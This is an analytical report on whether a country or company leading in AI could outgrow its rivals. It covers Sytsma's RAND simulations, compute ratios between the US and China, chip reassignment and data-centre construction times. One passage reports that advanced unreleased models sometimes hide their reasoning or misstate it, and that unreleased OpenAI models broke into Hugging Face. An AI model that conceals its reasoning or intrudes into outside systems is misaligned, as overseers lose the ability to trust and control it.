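Davidson finds diffusion a much stronger objection. Followers can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their models on the outputs of the leader's models. Competing American companies would want to sell to the whole world, and most of the factories and workers that AI could direct are outside the United States. Most of the new robots would therefore be made abroad, as would the robots they built. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology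 from spreading. He thinks a US-led bloc that extended today's export controls is most likely to make that effort.

A leader could also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet owns, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 per cent of the world economy claimed 90 per cent of the energy available in space, its rivals would have only a tenth of that energy even if they later matched its technology.

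Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more physical capital than the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. A company that began with $1 trillion of machines and doubled them every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, but later added that a company could double its capital faster with the AI it would have at the end of a software intelligence explosion.

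In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about how quickly technology would spread to rivals. He argued that leaking, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed, so if the leader progresses 100 times faster than normal, whatever rivals copy will be obsolete. At that pace, a six-month lead would be worth about 50 years of ordinary military progress. Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying as much as inventing. Kokotajlo accepted this for followers with equally good AI, but he had in mind followers six months behind in an intelligence explosion. Davidson estimated that such a gap might be like the leader having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast, and he agreed that copying might then be too slow.

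Davidson and Kokotajlo's remaining disagreement was mostly about how fast factories and other physical capital would grow. Davidson expected followers to have AI nearly as good as the leader's once software progress levelled off, and to catch up if the physical economy still had years of growth ahead. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half of the economy that mattered by then. Davidson replied that this would require physical capital to double in less than three months soon after the software explosion, and he thought it was hard to predict whether that would happen.

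How long rivals have to respond depends heavily on how quickly the leader can double its machinery. Suppose the leader starts with 10 per cent of the world's useful machinery and everyone else's stock doesn't grow. If the leader's stock doubles every three months, it overtakes the rest of the world combined in less than ten months. If it doubles every year, this takes more than three years, and a follower six months behind in AI has time to start building as well.

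Davidson pointed out that existing companies could slow the leader too. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent leader would get around a reluctant supplier, for example by stealing its data, buying the company or outbidding it for parts.

### The RAND model

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma studies how an economic lead grows or fades. Sytsma uses the title term for a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until no feasible response by the follower can restore the balance in time. Such an advantage does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone, and it may not last forever. It can arise from a modest lead because it depends on whether the gap is growing.

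His model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. It tracks gaps in technology (x), deployment, or how widely each economy uses AI (z), and hardware (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Zero means that they are equal, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. The gaps change each year as follows:

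**change in x = φ + λ₁·x + β·min(z, h)**

**change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λ₂·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)**

**change in h = ψ + λ₃·h + μ·y**

The first term in each equation is the leader's head start, which fades after a set time. The λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. If λ₁ is negative, followers close the technology gap by learning and copying, and at −0.14 the gap halves in about five years. A positive λ₁ means that better technology helps the leader improve its technology faster, as in the software feedback loop.

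The other terms connect the gaps. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it widely (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). When deployment outpaces hardware, the shortage slows deployment (τ). The last equation includes the income gap, y, because a richer economy can invest more in chips and data centres (μ). If ordinary capital adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful, y equals x + z. If capital adjusts slowly, the income gap takes longer to open.

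A lead can grow even when λ₁ is negative. Sytsma calls one way the development flywheel. With plentiful hardware, it occurs when:

**β·ρ > λ₁·λ₂**

A deployment gap of z can sustain a technology gap of β·z ÷ |λ₁|, the size at which learning from deployment balances copying by the follower. That technology gap can in turn sustain a deployment gap of β·ρ·z ÷ (λ₁·λ₂). If this is larger than z, which happens when β·ρ is greater than λ₁·λ₂, each gap enlarges the other. For example, if λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. The gaps then grow if β and ρ are both 0.3, since their product is 0.09, and shrink if both are 0.1, since their product is 0.01.

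When hardware is scarce, it limits deployment, but a leader that invests its extra income in hardware can turn the shortage to its advantage. If capital adjusts quickly, the lead grows when:

**β·μ > λ₁·(λ₃ + μ)**

Suppose λ₁ is −0.1, λ₃ is −0.2 and β is 0.5. If μ is 0.01, the left side is 0.005 and the right side 0.019, so the follower catches up. If μ is 0.05, the left side is 0.025 and the right side 0.015, so the lead grows, but slowly. The gap, measured in logarithms, would take about 20 years to double. Sytsma lets μ vary from 0.003 to 0.1, which he relates to spending between 0.3 and 10 per cent of national output on AI infrastructure each year.

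### What happened in the simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and followed each run for 20 years. In the table, a run converges if the gaps eventually close.

| Head start | Converge, fast capital | Reach a 100-fold income gap, fast capital | Converge, slow capital | Reach a 100-fold income gap, slow capital |
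|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

About 20 per cent of runs converge whatever the head start, because the feedback terms in the equations alone determine whether a gap eventually grows or shrinks. A longer head start makes the initial gap larger, so feedback widens it to a 100-fold gap within 20 years in more runs.

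The remaining runs diverge without getting that far. After 20 years, the leader is on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower. Saying that the leader wins in 80 per cent of runs would therefore be misleading, because many of those leads are still small enough for a determined follower to challenge.

A 100-fold gap is so extreme that a leader putting a tenth of its income into hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output on it every year. Of the 2,024 runs that reached this point, 1,942, or 96 per cent, had a positive λ₁. Of the other 82, reinvestment in hardware drove 80 and the development flywheel drove two. In runs that start with a flywheel, hardware usually becomes scarce as deployment grows, and reinvestment then takes over.

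With self-reinforcing technology, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma says that the fastest runs took three years and that runs without self-reinforcing technology typically took 14.5 years. The follower has to act before then, while it can still change the outcome.

### Acting early and acting late

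Sytsma tested two policies a follower might use to try to stop the leader. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, slowing its research and deployment. Ecosystem containment limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI, through measures such as procurement rules and technical standards. He applied each policy to the runs that would otherwise reach a 100-fold gap, starting once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. The table shows how many of those runs then stayed below 100-fold until year 20.

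| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When technology was self-reinforcing, strong denial usually failed, and it delayed the 100-fold gap by an average of only 1.3 years. It succeeded about 25 per cent of the time when applied earlier. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That conclusion fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology but not the runs without it, where strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial at the same fivefold gap and its success depended little on how early it began.

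With λ₁ at 0.25 and no other forces, feedback widens a twofold lead in technology to fivefold in 3.4 years and to 100-fold in another 4.2 years. A follower that waits for the fivefold gap has let almost half the time to a 100-fold lead pass. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, to 0.19, which stretches the remaining 4.2 years to 5.5.

The poor results depend partly on how strong Sytsma made the policies, because a reduction of 0.06 is too small to reverse most of the positive values he allowed. Both policies also work by holding the leader back. Sytsma did not simulate a follower that moves its own chips, money and people into AI, which is the response balance-of-power optimists have in mind.

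### How much depends on one range

The headline shares depend heavily on the range chosen for λ₁. Sytsma drew λ₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of the draws are positive. Every positive draw makes the gaps grow in the long run, whatever happens to deployment or hardware. These draws account for most of the 80 per cent of runs that diverged. Somewhat less than half of the runs with a negative λ₁ diverged.

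The 100-fold results are even more sensitive. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of them, or 78 per cent, reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, which is about 5 per cent. Combining these rates gives the overall share for any other view of how likely self-reinforcing technology is:

| Chance that λ₁ is positive | Share of runs reaching a 100-fold gap |
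|---|---|
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 0% | 5% |

Someone who thinks self-reinforcing technology is unlikely should therefore expect far fewer extreme outcomes than the headline shares suggest. Sytsma uses the simulations to explore what could happen under deep uncertainty and warns against reading them as forecasts, so this is mainly a problem for people who quote the shares as probabilities.

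The top of the range is based on guesses. Starting from Eth and Davidson's work on software progress, Sytsma assumed that automating AI research would make software improve four times as fast. He also assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy's technology and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after followers copy what they can. The top of the range would be about 0.21 if only a tenth remained, with 41 per cent of draws positive, and about 1.05 if half remained, with 78 per cent positive. Because the range draws on Forethought's research, the simulations are not independent evidence that an intelligence explosion is likely.

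Sytsma also keeps λ₁ constant for 20 years, whereas Forethought expects software progress to slow as it approaches its limits. This makes his largest gaps too easy to reach. But even his highest λ₁ is slow by Forethought's standards, since at that rate a gap measured in logarithms takes about 17 months to double. The ten-year average is therefore a poor guide to how long followers would have in a takeoff that lasted a year.

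The calculation behind the top of the range also assumes that only the leader has automated its AI research. A follower that automated its own research while the gap was still small might lower λ₁ by much more than strong denial does. It would still fall further behind if r, the measure of software feedback, were above 1, but by less than if it relied on human researchers alone.

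## The fastest response: noticing, deciding and reassigning existing chips

Once a follower has noticed the leader's advance and decided to respond, it can add research compute fastest by reassigning chips that are already running.

### Noticing the leader's advance

Satellites can photograph large data centres during construction, so a rival often learns of new capacity before the leader can use it. According to *AI scaling*, a research collection from Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

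Outsiders can sometimes trace individual chips too. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through monitoring systems linked to China Telecom's network. US export controls bar the sale of these chips to China, so their owner had good reason to hide them. But finding 32 chips reveals little about how many others are in the country.

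Software gains leave no such traces. A data centre looks much the same from outside after researchers find a way to get twice as much work from its chips. The same is true whether those chips are serving customers or training a model that will never go on sale.

Mills (2026) reported on the news site Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some staff want to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use.

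Before that article, a follower without spies could have learned about these models mainly from published results and accidents. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published its investigation of the break-in in late August. In both cases the model existed before outsiders had any evidence of it. The leader also chooses when to announce a result, though not when an accident becomes public.

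A follower can test a public model on the day of its release, but the results show what the leader had some time earlier. If the leader stops releasing its best models, the follower loses both that evidence and a model to learn from. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect weaker American models to slow Chinese companies because those companies would have less capable models to learn from.

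Spies would help, but they could not report what the leader's own staff do not know. Mills writes that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at both companies, and that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it. It therefore seems plausible that a follower would take one to six months to recognise an important internal advance, and a very secretive leader could make the delay longer.

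### Deciding to respond

A company needs its executives, and sometimes its board and investors, to accept lower income from customers. It can act within days if the danger is obvious. In late September 2026, press reports of a training pause at OpenAI and of a cancelled model release appeared three days apart. But stopping work is easier than agreeing on what to do instead. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called that month for companies to pace AI development. In mid-November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) was still proposing ways for companies to move their chips out of research, and its estimates assumed a January 2027 start. Even on that schedule, the first chips would be reassigned about four months after the call.

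Besides legal authority and agreement among its agencies, a government needs to know who has the chips and how they are being used. Many companies could not provide this information without first building a record of every job they run.

US export policy provides an example with known dates. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a worldwide licensing framework for AI chips in January 2025. In May 2025, under a new administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. Eighteen months later, on 19 November 2026, it formally withdrew most of the framework and introduced new controls. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the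 new rule, so at least three parts of the government were involved. The rule took effect three days after BIS filed it.

Those 18 months are probably a rough upper bound on how long a frightened government would take, since officials then faced no single emergency and industry was lobbying against them. But those officials were limiting a rival's chips, and ordering domestic companies to give up their own could meet more resistance.

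China might decide faster. Dan Wang argues in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the Chinese state can concentrate resources on huge tasks, and that the heads of its AI laboratories remember how Beijing treated the technology founder Jack Ma. But Beijing also restricts these laboratories' use of Nvidia chips because it wants them to buy Chinese ones and support its own chip industry. It would have to suspend that policy to mobilize every available chip.

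### How many chips each side has

Published estimates of the American lead in compute differ by a factor of more than 20. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, Forethought, 2026) puts it at about 9 to 1, and Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1. A report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares only the top five laboratories on each side and gets about 10 to 1. For 2024, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 per cent, a ratio of 5 to 1.

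Counting only a single year's production gives much larger ratios. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China if China received no foreign AI chips, legally or otherwise. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026 cites later Institute for Progress figures of about 6.89 million B300-equivalents for American production and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, China's largest AI chip company.

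| Source | US to China | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 5 to 1 | Advanced AI chips in 2024 |
| Wang, November 2026 | 7 to 1 | Compute capacity |
| Parrack, October 2026 | 9 to 1 | AI compute |
| Institute for Progress, laboratory comparison | 10 to 1 | The top five laboratories on each side |
| Institute for Progress, production estimate | 21–49 to 1 | Compute produced in 2026, with no exports to China or smuggling |
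| Hudson Institute, June 2026 | 43–111 to 1 | American and Huawei production in 2026 |

The stock of chips in China includes Nvidia chips that companies bought before the controls tightened and others that they smuggled in later. A count of Chinese production leaves both out. The figures of 21 and 49 differ because analysts disagree about which numerical precision to use when comparing chips, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, can do more calculations per second at lower precision.

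The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Counting by location assigns a data centre in Malaysia to Malaysia, even if a Chinese company rents all of it. Different guesses about rented and smuggled chips could easily explain the difference between 7 to 1 and 9 to 1.

Any ratio also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was new. If the American stock tripled in a year while China added one unit for every 43 added by the United States, an American lead of 9 to 1 would grow to 19 to 1. The stock is the right figure for a response that uses existing chips, but production becomes more important the longer the contest lasts.

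### Moving chips from customers to research

The quickest option for a company is to move its own chips from inference to research. The gain depends on how much of its compute already goes to research. In an illustrative breakdown by Larsen and Dean, a frontier company uses 64 per cent of its compute for research that makes AI more capable and 19 per cent for customers, while 7 per cent is idle. If it moved all the customer and idle compute to this research, the research share would rise from 64 to 90 per cent, a factor of only 1.4. That figure is optimistic, since some idle chips are spares for breakdowns.

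A company can triple its research compute this way only if it starts with no more than a third of its chips in research. The best candidates are large technology companies with many other uses for their chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI compute and did not use all of it for AI, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for OpenAI and barely 1 per cent for China's DeepSeek. Judging by these figures, which are more than a year old, an American company could probably respond faster to OpenAI or Anthropic than any single Chinese company could.

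There is plenty of compute outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. The share outside the leading laboratories may be shrinking, because OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

A company that moves chips away from serving customers loses revenue that pays for more chips. OpenAI uses part of its own compute to serve paying customers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. Some of the chips that run a company's models may also belong to a partner with its own plans for them. Some customers use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's chips, which OpenAI cannot reassign by itself. OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from those chips since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

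Engineers could probably start using idle chips within days. Reassigning chips that serve customers under contract might take one to three months, because the company has to break or renegotiate those contracts. Some of those chips may also lack the memory or fast connections that large training runs need.

### Renting or buying chips already in use

A follower without enough chips of its own can rent them from a cloud company. A small order normally takes days. But in May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. When few chips are free, a follower has to outbid the companies using them, and the leader can bid too.

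Chinese companies face a legal obstacle too. They have rented chips abroad that they could not import, and the US rule of November 2026 is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters of advanced AI chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in export law. One Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them, far too few for frontier research. Data centres that already provide more than this must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk future export restrictions.

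A government on the leader's side can lengthen a follower's mobilization time with a rule that takes effect in three days. The follower may need months to find a replacement.

A follower can also buy smuggled chips. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices of up to $3.4 million a server, five to six times the American price. The AI Futures Project had earlier estimated that export controls made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies overall. The two figures are compatible because the lower one is an average that includes chips bought more cheaply. A follower that needs extra chips in an emergency has to pay closer to the higher price. Supply may also be limited, since a few servers for sale in Shenzhen do not show that a buyer could find ten thousand.

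### Combining the chips of several firms

A larger but slower response is to combine several companies' chips in one project. The companies have to agree on who leads it, who owns the results and whether their engineers may see one another's secrets. In the United States they may also need protection from antitrust law. A government could force the companies to take part, but it would still need the engineers' cooperation.

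The chips may not work well together. Software written for Nvidia's chips does not run unchanged on Huawei's, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) lists China's still-maturing chip stacks (the chips and the software that runs on them) among the problems facing its laboratories. Larsen and Dean suggest measuring a company's compute in "H100-equivalents", which makes totals comparable but does not account for whether the chips can work together.

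Scattered sites are another problem, because the chips training one large model must constantly exchange results, and links between cities are much slower than links within a building. But this may be a limited problem. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest goes to experiments, many of which fit inside one data centre, so a combined project could run different experiments at different sites and keep its best site for the final training run.

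The delays below are rough estimates and start once the follower has decided to act.

| Response | Likely delay | Main cost | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a company's own chips to research | Days for idle chips; 1–3 months for chips serving customers | Lost revenue and customers | Contracts, partners that own the chips, chips unsuited to training |
| Rent or buy chips already in use | Days to weeks for small amounts; 3–6 months or more for large ones | High prices, especially for smuggled chips | Shortage of free chips, licences, the leader's competing bids |
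| Combine several firms' chips | 6–12 months or more | Lost secrets and independence | Negotiations, mixed chip types, scattered sites |

### How much faster research would go

Doubling research compute does not double the speed of research, because some work has to wait for earlier results. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI systems are equally capable. An exponent of about 0.51, close to a square root, connects these two numbers:

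**gain in research speed = (gain in research compute)^0.51**

The exponent is uncertain. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* expected research to slow by 40 per cent with a tenth of the compute, which implies an exponent of only about 0.22. They were describing human researchers, who need chips only for experiments. When AI systems do the research, extra chips also provide extra researchers, so Parrack's higher figure fits a takeoff better. The table gives both.

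| Response | Gain in research compute | Gain in speed, exponent 0.51 | Gain in speed, exponent 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company drops all customers and uses all idle chips | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Company triples its research compute | 3 times | 1.75 times | 1.3 times |
| Five equal laboratories combine | 5 times | 2.3 times | 1.4 times |
| Five equal laboratories triple their research compute and combine | 15 times | 4 times | 1.8 times |

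Suppose a follower is six months behind and would otherwise advance at the leader's pace. If it triples its research compute and the higher exponent is right, it makes 1.75 months of progress every month. It therefore gains 0.75 months on the leader each month and catches up after eight months. A project combining five laboratories would close the same gap in less than five months once it was running. But if the leader's research has meanwhile doubled in speed, a follower moving at 1.75 times the old pace still falls further behind.

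The leader can reassign chips too. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold if both sides gain proportionally from the same trick. How much each side gains from reassignment depends on how many chips it has left to move. A leader like Larsen and Dean's illustrative company can speed up its research by only about a fifth, whereas a follower with most of its chips in other uses can gain much more. Reassignment therefore helps a follower most against a leader that has already committed nearly all its chips to research.

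China gains from combining its laboratories only while the United States does not do the same. If five equal Chinese laboratories joined forces, and the leading American one had 3.5 times the compute of each, the Chinese project would have about 1.4 times the compute of its American rival and could do research about 1.2 times as fast. If both countries then combined all their compute, the American project would have nine times as much as the Chinese one and could work about three times as fast. A large Chinese project might itself persuade the United States to combine its compute.

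China would also have to give up a larger share of its compute for the same research effort. Parrack considers what happens if China puts half its compute into research and an American laboratory matches that amount. If the United States starts with 9 units of compute and China with 1, the United States would have 8.5 units left for everything else and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. A follower that catches up in research this way can run far fewer AI systems than the leader in its economy, armed forces and cyber defence.

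A follower can also reassign its existing chips only once, while the leader's supply keeps growing. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and OpenAI's internal forecasts imply roughly 2.5-fold annual growth through 2027. At those rates, a follower that tripled its compute through reassignment would match only 12 to 14 months of the leader's ordinary growth.

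*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute as a stricter limit. It ties growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete to growth in compute, and assumes that extra labour, human or artificial, cannot make up for a shortage of chips. If so, reassigning chips would speed up progress only briefly unless the follower kept adding more. The follower would also have more time to add them, because the same assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion.

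### The AI Futures Project's timetable for China

*AI 2027* depends on an assumption about how fast China could combine its chips, which the AI Futures Project explained in an essay defending the scenario. In the scenario, China begins to concentrate its compute in 2026 and has nearly finished by 2027. By then, a single national project has two-thirds of China's compute, or 10 per cent of the world total. American compute stays scattered, and the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent of the world total. By the formula above, that company's research would be about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as China's. The forecasters considered the quick timetable generous to China.

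Events have not visibly matched it. In November 2026 Wang still described DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as separate laboratories that had to scramble to rent or smuggle chips. In late October, Parrack discussed a combined Chinese effort as a possibility. Beijing could have started in secret, but taking two-thirds of the country's AI chips from their current users would be hard to hide, since many of those users are businesses that would notice the loss. A project that began now would have about a year to finish on the original timetable.

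The forecasters also expected China to keep about 15 per cent of the world's compute through 2027. If the United States now has nine times as much compute as China, and other countries still have a tenth of the total, China's share has fallen to about 9 per cent. Combining two-thirds of that, as in the timetable, would give Beijing 6 per cent of the world's compute. An American company with 15 to 20 per cent would still do research about 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast, roughly the gap that Parrack already sees between single laboratories.

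## Building new data centres, power and chips

Once a follower has reassigned its existing chips, it can add research compute only by getting new ones. How long this takes depends on what else it lacks. A company with an empty building and a power supply needs only the chips, while a country that cannot buy foreign chips may have to develop the machines that make them.

### From delivered chips to new factories

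Installing chips takes three to five months. Epoch AI allows 150 days from the completion of a data centre's roof to the start of operations, for workers to fit out the interior and install and connect the servers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) assumes four months from sale to use for Huawei's chips. Delivery can add to the delay. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to one of its clusters.

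A new data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips typically takes one to two years to build. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, reportedly built its Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in 122 days after being told the job would take two years.

Getting power to a data centre can take longer than constructing the building. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to construct, and Epoch AI expects two to three years for plants that serve AI. Builders can also face a long queue to connect to the grid, so many generate their own electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that at least three of the seven American sites in Stargate, a $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will burn gas on site. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists about 1.3 gigawatts of generating capacity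 and no grid power at Colossus 2, xAI's newer site.

This shortcut depends on turbine supply. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that makers of turbines, transformers and switchgear would need more factories to supply a much larger expansion. At normal profit margins, those factories are worth building only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years.

Making the chips causes the next delay. In an AI chip, packaging joins a processor to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that feed it data. Expanding an existing chip factory takes about two years. New equipment, much of it from ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install it and reduce the number of faulty chips. Packaging and memory plants also need specialised machines, so two years is a reasonable first guess for expanding them too.

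Epoch AI cites estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting production of 5,000 silicon wafers of high-bandwidth memory a month at the end of 2025, and that this will rise to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Each wafer then takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip.

A new advanced chip factory takes four to five years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, expected construction of its Arizona factory to take about three years, and permits and preparation add to that.

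Replacing foreign chipmaking equipment takes longest. US export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't have its own until after 2030. That date is less certain than the others because China still has to solve the engineering problems, and chip factories would then need time to install the machines.

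### How long gigawatt data centres take

Epoch AI measures construction times with satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible or appears in local permits. Its researchers estimate a site's power by identifying and measuring the cooling equipment outside, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. How much heat the equipment can remove indicates how much power the servers can draw, known as IT power. Epoch AI reports that about 80 per cent of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

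Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. A gigawatt can serve around a million American homes. The typical cost was $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land, buildings and electrical equipment.

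The range was based on forecasts, because no AI data centre had yet reached a gigawatt. Epoch AI expected five to do so by July 2026. The table compares those forecasts with Epoch AI's latest estimates of IT power. Facility power is 20 to 50 per cent higher than IT power, so the fourth column gives ranges.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Latest IT power | Implied facility power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
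| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.2–1.6 GW | Reached, probably in February or March |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.5–1.9 GW | Reached, probably between April and August |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | 636 MW | 0.8–1.0 GW | Probably not reached |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.8–1.0 GW | Probably not reached |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.0–1.2 GW | Probably reached by November |

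The dates in the last column are rough estimates, made by comparing the latest figures with Epoch AI's earlier records of each site's computing capacity and assuming that compute and power grew together. Three of the five sites have probably passed a gigawatt, and at least two of them were late. Fairwater Atlanta's capacity has hardly changed since June, so it may simply be smaller than Epoch AI expected.

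Colossus 2 is the fastest case. Epoch AI dates its land clearing to February 2025, so it took roughly 13 to 18 months to reach a gigawatt. xAI had projected 12. A delay of a few months is small for a project of this size, but it could use up a third of a one-year response window.

These construction times also exclude work done before construction starts, such as finding a site, arranging finance and ordering equipment. A follower that had done none of this would need longer.

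### What limits China

Commentators often see electricity supply as China's main advantage in AI. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes an enormous expansion of China's power supply that could help narrow the gap with the US. TechRadar's *'They can build a hospital in a weekend'* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned about China's energy and how fast it builds.

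Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimate that it runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. When they published the estimate in November 2026, Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much compute.

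Horinger has about 170 megawatts of IT power, or 14 per cent of Colossus 2's latest figure, but less than 6 per cent of Colossus 2's compute. Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt because Nvidia's chips are more efficient.

China also has far more electricity than its AI chips can use. Horinger had used about 11 per cent of all the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026. At the same power per chip, all the 910Cs sold would need about 1.5 gigawatts. By Epoch AI's figures, 30 gigawatts would be 2.5 per cent of China's generating capacity, so 1.5 gigawatts would be just over 0.1 per cent. Individual sites could still have to wait for a local connection.

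Construction speed is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* records that land clearing began in October 2023 and that the first AI building was operating by June 2025, 20 months later. Buildings on the campus have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation, so Horinger provides no evidence that China builds faster than the United States.

But a shortage of chips may have slowed the work. One building was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from several cooling towers, but did not start operating until May 2026. A company that expects to wait for chips has little reason to hurry with the cooling. Epoch AI does not say why the building took so long, and a problem with the cooling equipment could also explain the delay.

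The evidence of a chip shortage is much stronger. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. Only about 240,000 of its 2026 chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the rest use stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory or a slower type. The stockpile will probably run out this year.

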